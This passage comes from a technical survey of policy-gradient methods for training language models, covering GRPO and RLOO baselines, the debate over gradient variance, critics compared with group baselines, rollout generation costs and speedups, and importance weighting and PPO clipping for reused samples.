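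All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage, and none provides a signal when the whole group earns the same reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) found that the share of responses in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during a GRPO run on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards. Reward-model scores seldom tie exactly, so RLHF largely avoids this problem, but it is more exposed to the effects of dividing by the standard deviation.

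### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, GRPO's expected gradient for the prompt is therefore

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

GRPO thus maximizes an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). For a single prompt, both objectives have their maximum at the same point, but the transformation changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. A small improvement at a success rate of 1% or 99% counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

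Small groups limit this effect because they rarely include a correct response to a very hard prompt. If exactly one response in a group of 8 is correct, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies its advantage by nearly 3. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a factor of up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

With learned rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify meaningless differences. If two responses to a prompt score 5.00 and 5.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 2 and 8. A gap of 0.01 is practically no difference, so the first update would mostly reinforce the reward model's errors. Wei and colleagues describe this problem in simulated control tasks, where the standard deviations of groups can differ by orders of magnitude, so they use Dr. GRPO there.

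### How close a group average comes to an ideal baseline

A baseline from only a few responses is itself noisy. Zhou and colleagues calculate what this costs by writing the gradient as an average over pairs of responses. Their analysis uses the leave-one-out average and, in its main form, no division by the standard deviation, so strictly it applies to RLOO. For one prompt, with $s_i$ the score function of response $i$, the estimate equals

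$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

A response's reward minus the average reward of the others equals the average of its reward differences from each of them. Substituting this into the gradient gives a term for every ordered pair of responses, and combining the two terms for each pair proves the formula. Each pair therefore moves probability from the worse response to the better one, in proportion to the gap in reward.

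Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 splits its error into uncorrelated parts. Gong and colleagues derive the exact mean squared error for $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - \nabla J\|^2 = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_1 + \frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The constant $c_2$ is the noise that remains even when the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward, and $c_3$ determines the extra error from estimating that baseline. This extra error shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the group size, so it soon becomes small compared with the other terms. The formula implies a best group size for a fixed sampling budget.

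The example with rewards 11 and 10 has only one prompt, and the ideal baseline removes all the noise, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ are zero and only the last term is left. With two responses, the variance is 0.0625 using RLOO and 13.8 using no baseline. With eight responses, these fall to 0.0022 and 3.4.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on 500 arithmetic questions, using language models with half a billion parameters and scoring responses by their final answers. They compared gradient estimates with no baseline, the group baseline, and an "oracle" baseline equal to the true expected reward. The estimates without a baseline had the largest error in every setting. The group baseline was close to the oracle at a group size of 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64.

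Eight responses may still give an inaccurate gradient, since even the oracle's estimate is noisy. The oracle is the best baseline that depends on the prompt alone, provided that rewards are uncorrelated with squared gradient length. A good critic could do better because it also uses the text written so far.

### Baselines from one response per prompt

A system that samples only one response per prompt needs a baseline from elsewhere. The simplest is a running average of all past rewards, which corrects for the overall reward level but ignores differences between easy and hard prompts. Another baseline is the reward of a second response, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable token.

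Xu and Ding instead keep a separate record for each prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards, the record holds discounted counts of successes, $\alpha$, and failures, $\beta$, and the baseline is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each new response, they multiply both counts by a factor $\rho$ below 1 and add the new result. With $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the baseline is 0.75, so a failed response gets an advantage of −0.75. The counts then become 5.4 and 2.8, and the next baseline is 0.66.

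The factor $\rho$ falls as the policy moves away from the version that last answered the prompt, so old results lose weight faster when the policy changes quickly. An outdated baseline makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, because the baseline was fixed before the policy generated the new response. For other kinds of reward, the method keeps a moving average, so it could also work with a reward model. However, it needs prompts that come up repeatedly, and the experiments used eight responses per prompt for the initial estimates.

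In training on mathematics with a Python tool, using the record as the baseline reduced the variance of the advantages by nearly half compared with using raw rewards. The trained model averaged 56.0% accuracy on five competition benchmarks, against 55.7% for GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 responses, the scores were 63.8% and 60.4%. The method also selects prompts by estimated difficulty and scales advantages across the whole batch, so the improvement may not come entirely from the baseline.

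Other single-response methods differ in whether they use a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains agents without one and describes a competing method, SAO, that learns a value baseline.

### The dispute over variance

The 2024 Cohere paper *Back to Basics* argued that variance is a minor concern in RLHF. Warnings about noisy gradients came from work on policies that started out random or weak, whereas a fine-tuned language model starts out strong and concentrates its probability on few tokens. In the dialogue model the paper examined, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens had more than 90%.

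They tested the argument on summaries of forum posts and on assistant dialogues, using policies with about 7 billion parameters and learned reward models. When they ran PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, the least biased and noisiest setting. Clipping, PPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

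The paper reports that vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, beat standard PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, here GPT-4, picks the model's answer over a reference answer. The individual results range slightly wider, from 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points.

These experiments are better evidence against bias than against noise reduction. Vanilla policy gradient still subtracts a critic's prediction as a baseline. RLOO with four responses per prompt beat REINFORCE with a running-average baseline by 5.8 to 8.8 points, though RLOO also used more responses per prompt. The largest gap may also reflect a poor PPO run, since PPO's responses on that dialogue task shrank to an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO.

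Li and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in 2026 from mathematics tasks with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Their models often improved for hundreds of steps and then collapsed, as gradient size surged and accuracy dropped sharply. High gradient variance preceded the surge. GRPO and RLOO runs collapsed even though both methods subtract a group baseline.

Their remedy, the optimal token baseline, applies the variance-minimizing formula at every token position. It weights each response's reward by the gradient size its tokens have accumulated so far:

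$$\hat{B}_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\, \hat{W}_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{W}_t^{(i)}}, \qquad \hat{W}_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k \le t} \hat{w}_k^{(i)}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the output-layer approximation from the previous section, which is near zero for predictable tokens. Suppose a correct and a wrong response have each accumulated a weight of 5 by some position, so the baseline there is 0.5. If their weights are 30 and 10 respectively at a later position, the baseline rises to 0.75 and the correct response's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The response with the larger gradient thus gets a smaller multiplier, which limits its contribution to the noise.

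Training with this baseline stayed stable, and a group size of 4 performed about as well as a group size of 32 while using 66% fewer tokens, or 68% fewer when the model could run Python code. With 16 responses per prompt, the models reached a peak score of 30.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 25.3% with GRPO. With Python, the peak scores were 28.1% and 18.5%. Changing the baseline prevented the collapses, so gradient noise was probably a cause of them and not just a symptom.

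In the practical formula, each response's own reward and tokens enter its baseline, and the resulting bias can change the direction of the gradient as well as its length. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible because it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, but that is less reassuring for a group of 4.

### Does response length explain the difference?

The two papers studied very different conditions:

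| | *Back to Basics* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned reward model | Check of the final answer |
| Response length | 17 to 61 tokens on average for policy-gradient methods in the dialogue test | Up to 8,192 tokens |
| Starting policy | After supervised fine-tuning | Pretrained base model |
| Main outcome | Reward and win rate | Stability and accuracy |

Length is a plausible explanation, because noise accumulates over uncertain token choices while the reward arrives only once. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that act over many steps. It expresses the variance as the product of the squared gradient norm and the variance of the reward signal after subtracting the baseline. A baseline reduces only the second factor, and the first can be large when the policy takes rare actions.

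Wei and colleagues provide direct evidence, though from simulated control tasks rather than language. They prove that if total reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of plain REINFORCE grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. They then lengthened two tasks from 5 to 200 actions and measured GRPO's noise scale, which is one divided by the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample. It rose from 13 to 533 on a pendulum-balancing task, and from 144 to 4,032 on the harder task of making a simulated animal run.

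So length alone can turn a minor noise problem into a major one. But it can't be the whole explanation for language models. Longer responses don't always have larger gradients, and Li and colleagues found that training still collapsed early when they used length in place of their approximation in the baseline. The starting policy probably matters too, because the argument in *Back to Basics* for ignoring variance depends on fine-tuning having already concentrated the policy on few tokens. Separating these causes would take an experiment that varies only length and keeps the language model and the kind of reward the same.

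### The case for a critic in multi-turn tasks

A group baseline seems least suitable when responses to the same prompt lead to very different situations. *SocialRL*, a method for training models in extended dialogue, keeps PPO's critic for this reason. By the fifth turn, one conversation may be close to agreement while another has broken down, yet a group baseline treats their fifth turns alike. The paper derives the extra variance that results:

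$$\Delta = \sum_m \mathbb{E}\Big[\|U_m\|^2\,\big(V(s_{m-1}) - b_m\big)^2\Big]$$

where $U_m$ is the score function of turn $m$, $V(s_{m-1})$ is the true expected return before that turn, and $b_m$ is the group baseline. The derivation gives PPO a perfect critic, so it shows the most a critic could gain. The paper's experiments use a language model as the judge and so come closer to RLHF than most. But they change the reward design along with the algorithm, and the better results can't be credited to the critic alone.

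Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs in which PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective. They describe each method by its noise scale $\nu$ and its alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

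Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but cannot raise the expected cosine above $c$. Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group baseline gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 128 responses, the expected cosines are 0.60 and 0.34 respectively, so the critic is much better. The two methods are equal at 1,500 responses, and with 10,000 the group baseline is better, at 0.95 compared with 0.80 for the critic.

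The language-model results follow this pattern. On single-turn mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant with batches of 1,024 or more. For agents that worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The two tasks also differ in more than length, so the number of turns alone may not explain why GRPO caught up at a larger batch size in the terminal.

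This account also explains the $\lambda$ test in *Back to Basics*. Those dialogue runs used short responses and batches of 2,048, so averaging had already removed much of the noise, but the critic's bias remained. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of their most lightly bootstrapped variant at every batch size. A critic can therefore be useful as a baseline even when bootstrapping from it doesn't help.

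Whether a critic saves computation also depends on the batch size. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation (an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. But these critics received information that an RLHF critic would usually lack: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a critic trained on reward-model scores may predict less accurately and save less computation.

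## What fresh samples cost

Generating responses usually takes more than half the time in an RLHF training step, although it needs much less arithmetic than the update that follows. The policy produces tokens one after another, and a few very long responses often leave most of the hardware idle. Several methods speed up generation while keeping the samples on-policy, but each helps only under certain conditions.

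### Why generation is slow

Running one token through a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training on that token takes about six, because it also requires working backwards through the network to compute the gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 1,000-token response takes about 16 trillion operations to generate and 48 trillion to train on.

However, generation took more time than training when Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this size on mathematics problems with checkable answers, in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*. In an average step, generation took 133.6 seconds and training took 31.4. In each step, the policy also read the finished responses to recompute their token probabilities. This pass needs about as much arithmetic as generation and covers the same tokens, but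 it took only 17.9 seconds, so generation took about 7.5 times as long.

Reading is fast because all the tokens are known in advance, so the processors can work on them together. During generation, each token depends on the one before, and the processors must fetch all the model's parameters from memory for every new token. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model across pairs of graphics processors (GPUs). At two bytes per parameter, each GPU in a pair holds 8 gigabytes, which an NVIDIA A40 needs at least 11.5 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.05 milliseconds. The measured time was 15.4 milliseconds per token, so the GPUs must have spent most of it reading from memory.

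The remedy is to generate many responses at once, since one fetch of the parameters can serve all of them. With 128 responses spread over four such pairs, a step took 24.4 milliseconds, so each pair produced 32 times as many tokens in 59% more time. Memory limits the number of responses, because the GPUs must also store intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for all the earlier tokens of each response. They read this cache again at every step. In *Seer*, a 2025 paper on training at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Qin, He and colleagues report that the cache for a single reasoning response can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes.

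### How much of the time generation takes

Zhao and colleagues measured synchronous training, in which each update waits until every response in the batch is finished. Generation took 64% to 82% of the time, and its share rose with the maximum response length. They call this RLHF, but they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found shares of 50% to 76%, and Qin and colleagues found 63% to 87%. The first three rows below come from *TAILROLL* and the others from *Seer*.

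| Model and workload | Response length in tokens | Generation's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, lengths replayed from a log of image-and-text requests | Median 77, 99th percentile 2,664 | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B, competition mathematics | Median 5,434, limit 8,192 | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B, mixed tasks | Median 366, 99th percentile 6,269 | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, reasoning about images and text | Average 7,615 | 63% |
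| Moonlight, mathematics | Average 22,386 | 84% |
| Kimi K2, mathematics | Average 38,959 | 87% |

Generation generally takes a larger share of the time when responses are longer, but its share is larger for the mixed tasks than for competition mathematics, even though their median response is much shorter. This is probably because generation continues until the longest response is finished, while training time depends on the total number of tokens. A batch of mostly short responses with a few long ones is therefore slow to generate but quick to train on.

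The software also affects how much of the time goes to generation. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for PPO with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the paper's own system, generation took 47% to 61% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it took 56% in that system and 69% in an older one, DeepSpeed-Chat, which generated text less than half as fast. With 70 billion parameters, generation took only 33% of the time in DeepSpeed-Chat, because everything else was slow too.

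Higher figures are common in introductions. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the same paper, puts the share at "over 90%" for models that write thousands of tokens per response, but doesn't break it down by stage. *APRIL* (2025) also gives more than 90%, and a blog post from vLLM (2025), a project that develops generation software, gives "up to 90%" for long reasoning. Kimi K2 reached 87% with an average of 39,000 tokens, so 90% is plausible at the high end, but it is a poor guide to RLHF with ordinary chat responses.

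Faster generation helps more when generation takes up a larger share of each step. Doubling its speed makes the whole step 1.8 times as fast if generation takes 90% of the time, but only 1.3 times as fast if it takes 50%.

### Which costs are specific to PPO

Every method that learns from new samples has to generate them, train the policy and copy the updated parameters to the generation software. The copying took 1% to 2.5% of the time in the OpenRLHF measurements and 2% to 6% in those of Qin and colleagues. A reference model is necessary only with a KL penalty, and a reward model only with learned rewards. PPO and GRPO both need these two models when they train on human preferences, but PPO also needs a critic.

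If all four models are the same size, PPO needs about 20 operations per parameter for each response token. Generation takes 2 and training the policy takes 6. The reference and reward models take 2 each for a forward pass, and the critic takes 8 because it needs both a forward pass and training. Removing the critic cuts the arithmetic by 40%. GRPO needs only 8 operations if a program checks the responses in place of a reward model and there is no KL penalty, and generation is a quarter of them.

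The saving in time is smaller, because the critic processes finished text and can run alongside the policy on other GPUs. It still occupies hardware, and Hu and colleagues (2024) assigned it 4 of 16 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model, the same number as for generation. A critic can also make up for the hardware it uses by reducing the number of samples each update needs, as it did in Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks.

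### The long tail of response lengths

In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics training, about 11% of responses exceeded 8,000 tokens and 2% exceeded 16,000. A typical batch of 128 would contain 114 responses below 8,000 tokens, 11 between the two thresholds and 3 above 16,000. To see how this affects the hardware, suppose that the responses in these three groups are exactly 3,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens long, respectively, and that each of eight GPUs holds a copy of the model and starts with 16 responses.

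| Token positions | Responses still in progress | GPUs with work | Share of all tokens | Share of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | 128 | 8 | 72% | 15% |
| 3,001 to 12,000 | 14 | At most 8 | 24% | 45% |
| 12,001 to 20,000 | 3 | At most 3 | 4% | 40% |

For the last 40% of the steps, at least five of the eight GPUs are idle. Any GPU still working does little computation, because it spends nearly all its time fetching parameters for one response. Steps with many responses take longer, but even if the difference is 59%, as in the measurements above, the last 40% of the steps still take up 37% of the time.

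Real batches can be worse. Zhao and colleagues found that average GPU throughput fell from 13.7 trillion operations per second early in generation to 0.11 trillion near the end. They also report that only one response was unfinished for 46% to 82% of the generation time. Those percentages seem too high for their length distribution, because with a limit of 16,000 tokens, nearly three responses per batch would reach the limit together. They may have measured each group of GPUs separately.

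Other workloads have similar tails. In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe production responses from DeepSeek-R1, the longest of which was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. They estimate that existing systems lose 10% to 70% of the GPUs' potential performance because of uneven lengths. The problem also occurs when most responses are short. In a *TAILROLL* workload with a median of 101 tokens, the 99th percentile was 1,116, and the Huawei Ascend processors were idle for 31% of the generation time.

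A lower length limit reduces the wait for the longest responses, but it also cuts off responses that might have reached a correct answer. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by training on samples from an earlier policy, but those samples are off-policy.

### Speeding up generation without using old samples

The methods below have different targets, so their gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | Measured gain | Where it helps least |
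|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding (Iso and colleagues) | Generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, whole step 1.35 to 1.41 times | Many responses in progress at once |
| Length-aware scheduling (Qin and colleagues) | Generation 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast | Enough memory to start all responses at once |
| Regrouping GPUs for the last responses (Zhao and colleagues) | Whole step 1.05 to 1.37 times as fast | Short responses or similar lengths |
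| Overlapping scoring with generation (*OPPO*) | 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast to the same reward | No reward model |

**Speculative decoding** uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. If few responses are in progress, this pass takes about as long as generating a single token.

The checking rule preserves the policy's distribution exactly. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability $q$ and the policy gives it $p$, the software keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p-q)$ and discards the remaining proposed tokens. Suppose the draft model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software keeps the first token 75% of the time when the draft model proposes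 it, so it appears with probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The second appears whenever the draft model proposes it or the software rejects the first, so its probability is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$.

A bad draft model therefore costs speed but doesn't distort the samples. The chance of keeping a proposed token equals the overlap between the two distributions, as *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) notes, which is 0.8 in this example. Iso and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting gain:

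$$S \le \frac{1}{R/\alpha + (1-R)}$$

Here $S$ is the speed-up of the whole step, $R$ is generation's share of the time, and $\alpha$ is the average number of tokens produced per checking pass. In their run from a pretrained base model, $R$ was 0.66 and $\alpha$ was 3.3, so the maximum speed-up was 1.86. The actual speed-up was 1.41. The formula ignores the time taken by drafting and checking. Accuracy during training was practically the same with and without speculative decoding.

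Longer drafts slowed generation. In the run that started from a model that had already learned to reason, going from three to seven proposed tokens raised $\alpha$ from 2.8 to 3.5, but generation became 1.4 times slower than with no speculation. When many responses are in progress, the GPUs have less spare capacity, so checking tokens that the policy then rejects adds noticeable time.

The draft model also has to match a policy that changes with every update and share GPU memory with it, as *NgramRL* (2026) describes. In the same reasoning run, a draft model trained on the policy's own responses made generation 1.5 times as fast, compared with only 1.2 times for one trained on general chat. *Intern-S2-Preview* keeps training the draft model throughout the run and reports that generation became about twice as fast and the whole run 1.7 times as fast, which implies that generation had been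 taking about 82% of the time. Qin and colleagues need no draft model because they predict the next tokens from other responses to the same prompt. This added 20% to 31% to generation speed, on top of the gain from scheduling.

**Length-aware scheduling** starts the responses expected to be longest early. Qin and colleagues first generate one response per prompt and use its length to predict the lengths of the others, since responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. They also divide generation into short segments so that a response can move to a GPU with free memory. Their scheduler reached 96% of the speed of one given all the lengths in advance.

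Gholipour and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from knowing the lengths. A scheduler given the exact length of every response finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time. Memory probably explains the disagreement. In the *TAILROLL* tests, all responses could start right away, so generation took as long as the longest response, regardless of order. In one of Qin and colleagues' runs, responses had to queue for memory, and the last 5% to finish had started, on average, 42% of the way through.

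Some schedulers also change which samples the policy learns from. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts more responses than an update needs and trains on those that finish first, which reduced idle GPU time from 74% to under 6%. In its fully on-policy mode, the system discards unfinished responses and later restarts their prompts. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a short guess half the time and a long solution half the time. If the system discards each long solution once and keeps whatever the second attempt produces, about three quarters of the samples it trains on will be guesses. Every sample comes from the current policy, but the selection favours short ones, so the gradient estimate is biased. The idle-time figures also don't count the computation used to generate the discarded text.

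**Regrouping the GPUs** speeds up the final phase, when only a few responses are left. With a single response, spreading the model over eight GPUs instead of two cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, because each GPU had fewer parameters to fetch. With 128 responses, the same change raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results. Zhao and colleagues therefore start with small groups and merge them when the predicted time saved exceeds the time needed to switch.

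Their largest gain was on H100 GPUs with a limit of 24,000 tokens, where the average step time fell from 172.5 to 125.6 seconds. They averaged only over steps in which at least one response reached the limit, so gains over a whole run may be smaller. The gains also depend on the fast connections within one server. Qin and colleagues warn that using idle servers to speed up the last responses often achieves little and can slow them down.

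A simpler approach moves whole responses from crowded processors to idle ones. The new processor can rebuild the stored results by reading the text so far, which Gholipour and colleagues found about ten times faster per token than writing it. These moves shortened generation by 12% in competition mathematics but by about 4% at most in the other workloads, even where they halved idle time, because the longest response still had to finish. The system can also stop that response once the other three responses to its prompt are complete, but this again removes long responses from the training data.

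**Overlapping scoring with generation** is useful mainly in RLHF with learned rewards, because checking answers with a program usually takes too little work for the overlap to matter. *OPPO* passes each finished piece of text to the reward model while the policy continues writing. The reward model has processed nearly all of the response by the time it ends, and the final score is unchanged. On questions from Stack Exchange, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward in 3,500 minutes instead of 4,200. Very small pieces cause too much switching between models, while very large ones leave little to overlap.

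The full *OPPO* system is 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as ordinary PPO, but most of that gain comes from postponing long responses. It starts a few more prompts than it needs, updates on the first responses to finish and continues the others in the next step. It postponed about a fifth of the responses. Because the policy changes between steps, those responses begin with text from an older version of the policy.

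## Reusing old samples

PPO takes several update steps on each batch, and many training systems now use responses generated several updates earlier. The policy-gradient formula is valid only for samples from the current policy, so a plain average over old samples gives a biased estimate of the gradient. Weighting each sample can correct this, but for long responses the weights can add so much noise that most of the batch is wasted.

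### Importance weights

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses. The importance weight of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\mu$:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

For any quantity $f(y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w(x,y)\, f(y)\big]$$

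A weighted average over old responses therefore has the right expected value, as long as $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to every response the current policy can produce. For the gradient, $f$ is the advantage times the score function.

Suppose the old policy generated two responses equally often, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights are 1.6 and 0.4. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the plain average over old samples is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.8, which is the current policy's expected reward.

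A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios $\rho_t$ of its tokens, so small changes in token probabilities can make a long response's weight very large or very small. If each token in a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

The weights average to 1 over all the responses $\mu$ might generate, so at most one response in 21,000 can have a weight of 21,000. Most batches contain no such response and miss its contribution. In the rare batch that contains one, it outweighs all the other responses. The estimate is therefore right only on average over a huge number of batches.

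Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this problem with the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an ESS of $13^2/103$, or about 1.6, so their estimate is roughly as precise as one from 1.6 equally weighted responses. This comparison assumes the weights are only weakly related to the gradients.

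The effective sample size (ESS) drops sharply as responses get longer. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ESS of a large batch is about 78% of the batch size for 100-token responses but only 8% for 1,000-token responses. A high ESS also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. For example, four responses that each have a weight of 0.5 have an ESS of 4, even though the batch lacks the responses that have become more likely under the current policy.

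### Weights for tokens or for whole responses

Many implementations avoid the product by weighting each token's term in the gradient by that token's own ratio:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives this as an approximation. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, their product is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, and the gradient of that sum gives exactly the token weights. For 1,000 tokens, the approximation is close when $\delta_t = 0.0001$ (1.1, compared with a true weight of 1.105) but far off when $\delta_t = 0.01$ (11, compared with 21,000).

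*FlashREINFORCE* explains that token weights correct for the choice of each token but not for the text before it. Suppose the old policy began 10% of its proofs by assuming the opposite of the claim, and the current policy begins half of them that way. The weights correct the opening, but every later token in those proofs still counts as if only 10% of proofs began that way.

The rewards are out of date too, because they depend on how the old policy finished each response. *COPC* (2026) calls this advantage staleness and corrects the advantages as well as the token weights. In its experiments on search and tool-assisted mathematics, training steps ran 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO.

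*FlashREINFORCE* also shows that token weights leave an error of at most $A_{\max} T^2 \bar\kappa$ in the objective, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions. With 1,000 tokens and a largest advantage of 1, the bound reaches 1 when $\bar\kappa$ is one millionth, and from there it guarantees nothing. Because it covers the worst case, the bound is more useful for seeing how the risk grows with length than for estimating the usual error. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) has a similar bound for the gradient, which grows exponentially with the sum of the absolute log-ratios.

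*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues for response-level weights when one reward covers the whole response. If two responses share an opening, token-level weighting gives the opening the same weights in both, even if the current policy is much more likely to produce one of the endings. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a choice between objectives. Response-level weights give an unbiased gradient of the expected reward, while token weights give an unbiased and far less noisy gradient of a substitute for it.

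GSPO weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is 1.01 in the example where the true weight is 21,000. This weight is easy to work with, but it does not correct the average for the samples having come from an older policy.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO uses token weights and adds a limit, so that it can take several steps on one batch. For each token it maximizes

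$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ to the nearest end of it. At the first step all ratios are 1 and clipping does nothing. Later steps change the ratios, with these effects for $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
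| +1 | 1.1 | Becomes more likely |
| +1 | 1.3 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.7 | Becomes more likely |
| −1 | 0.7 | No gradient |
| −1 | 5 | Becomes less likely, with a weight of 5 |

A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. The probability can still move back towards the old policy.

Clipping biases the gradient because it selectively drops the tokens whose probabilities have already moved furthest in the rewarded direction. PPO's updates have this bias as well as the error in the token weights, but reusing samples allows more progress per batch. When the samples are nearly fresh, few tokens reach the clipping limit, which fits the finding in *Back to Basics* that removing clipping did no harm.

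Clipping also limits changes to the policy less than it appears to. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, point out that it checks only the sampled token, not the rest of the vocabulary. The probability ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. A token that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% has a ratio of 10, although its probability has risen by only 0.09 percentage points. A token that falls from 90% to 75% has lost 15 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.83 is within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

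### Truncation and masking

The case in the last row of the table is a weakness when samples are old, because nothing caps the weight of a token with a negative advantage. Truncation caps the weight itself at a threshold $c$, while masking discards any sample whose weight exceeds $c$. Both can apply to tokens or whole responses.

*Part II* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, describes several variants. CISPO keeps the weight within a range but, unlike PPO, lets every token contribute to the gradient. TOPR gives good responses a weight of 1 and truncates only the weights of bad ones.

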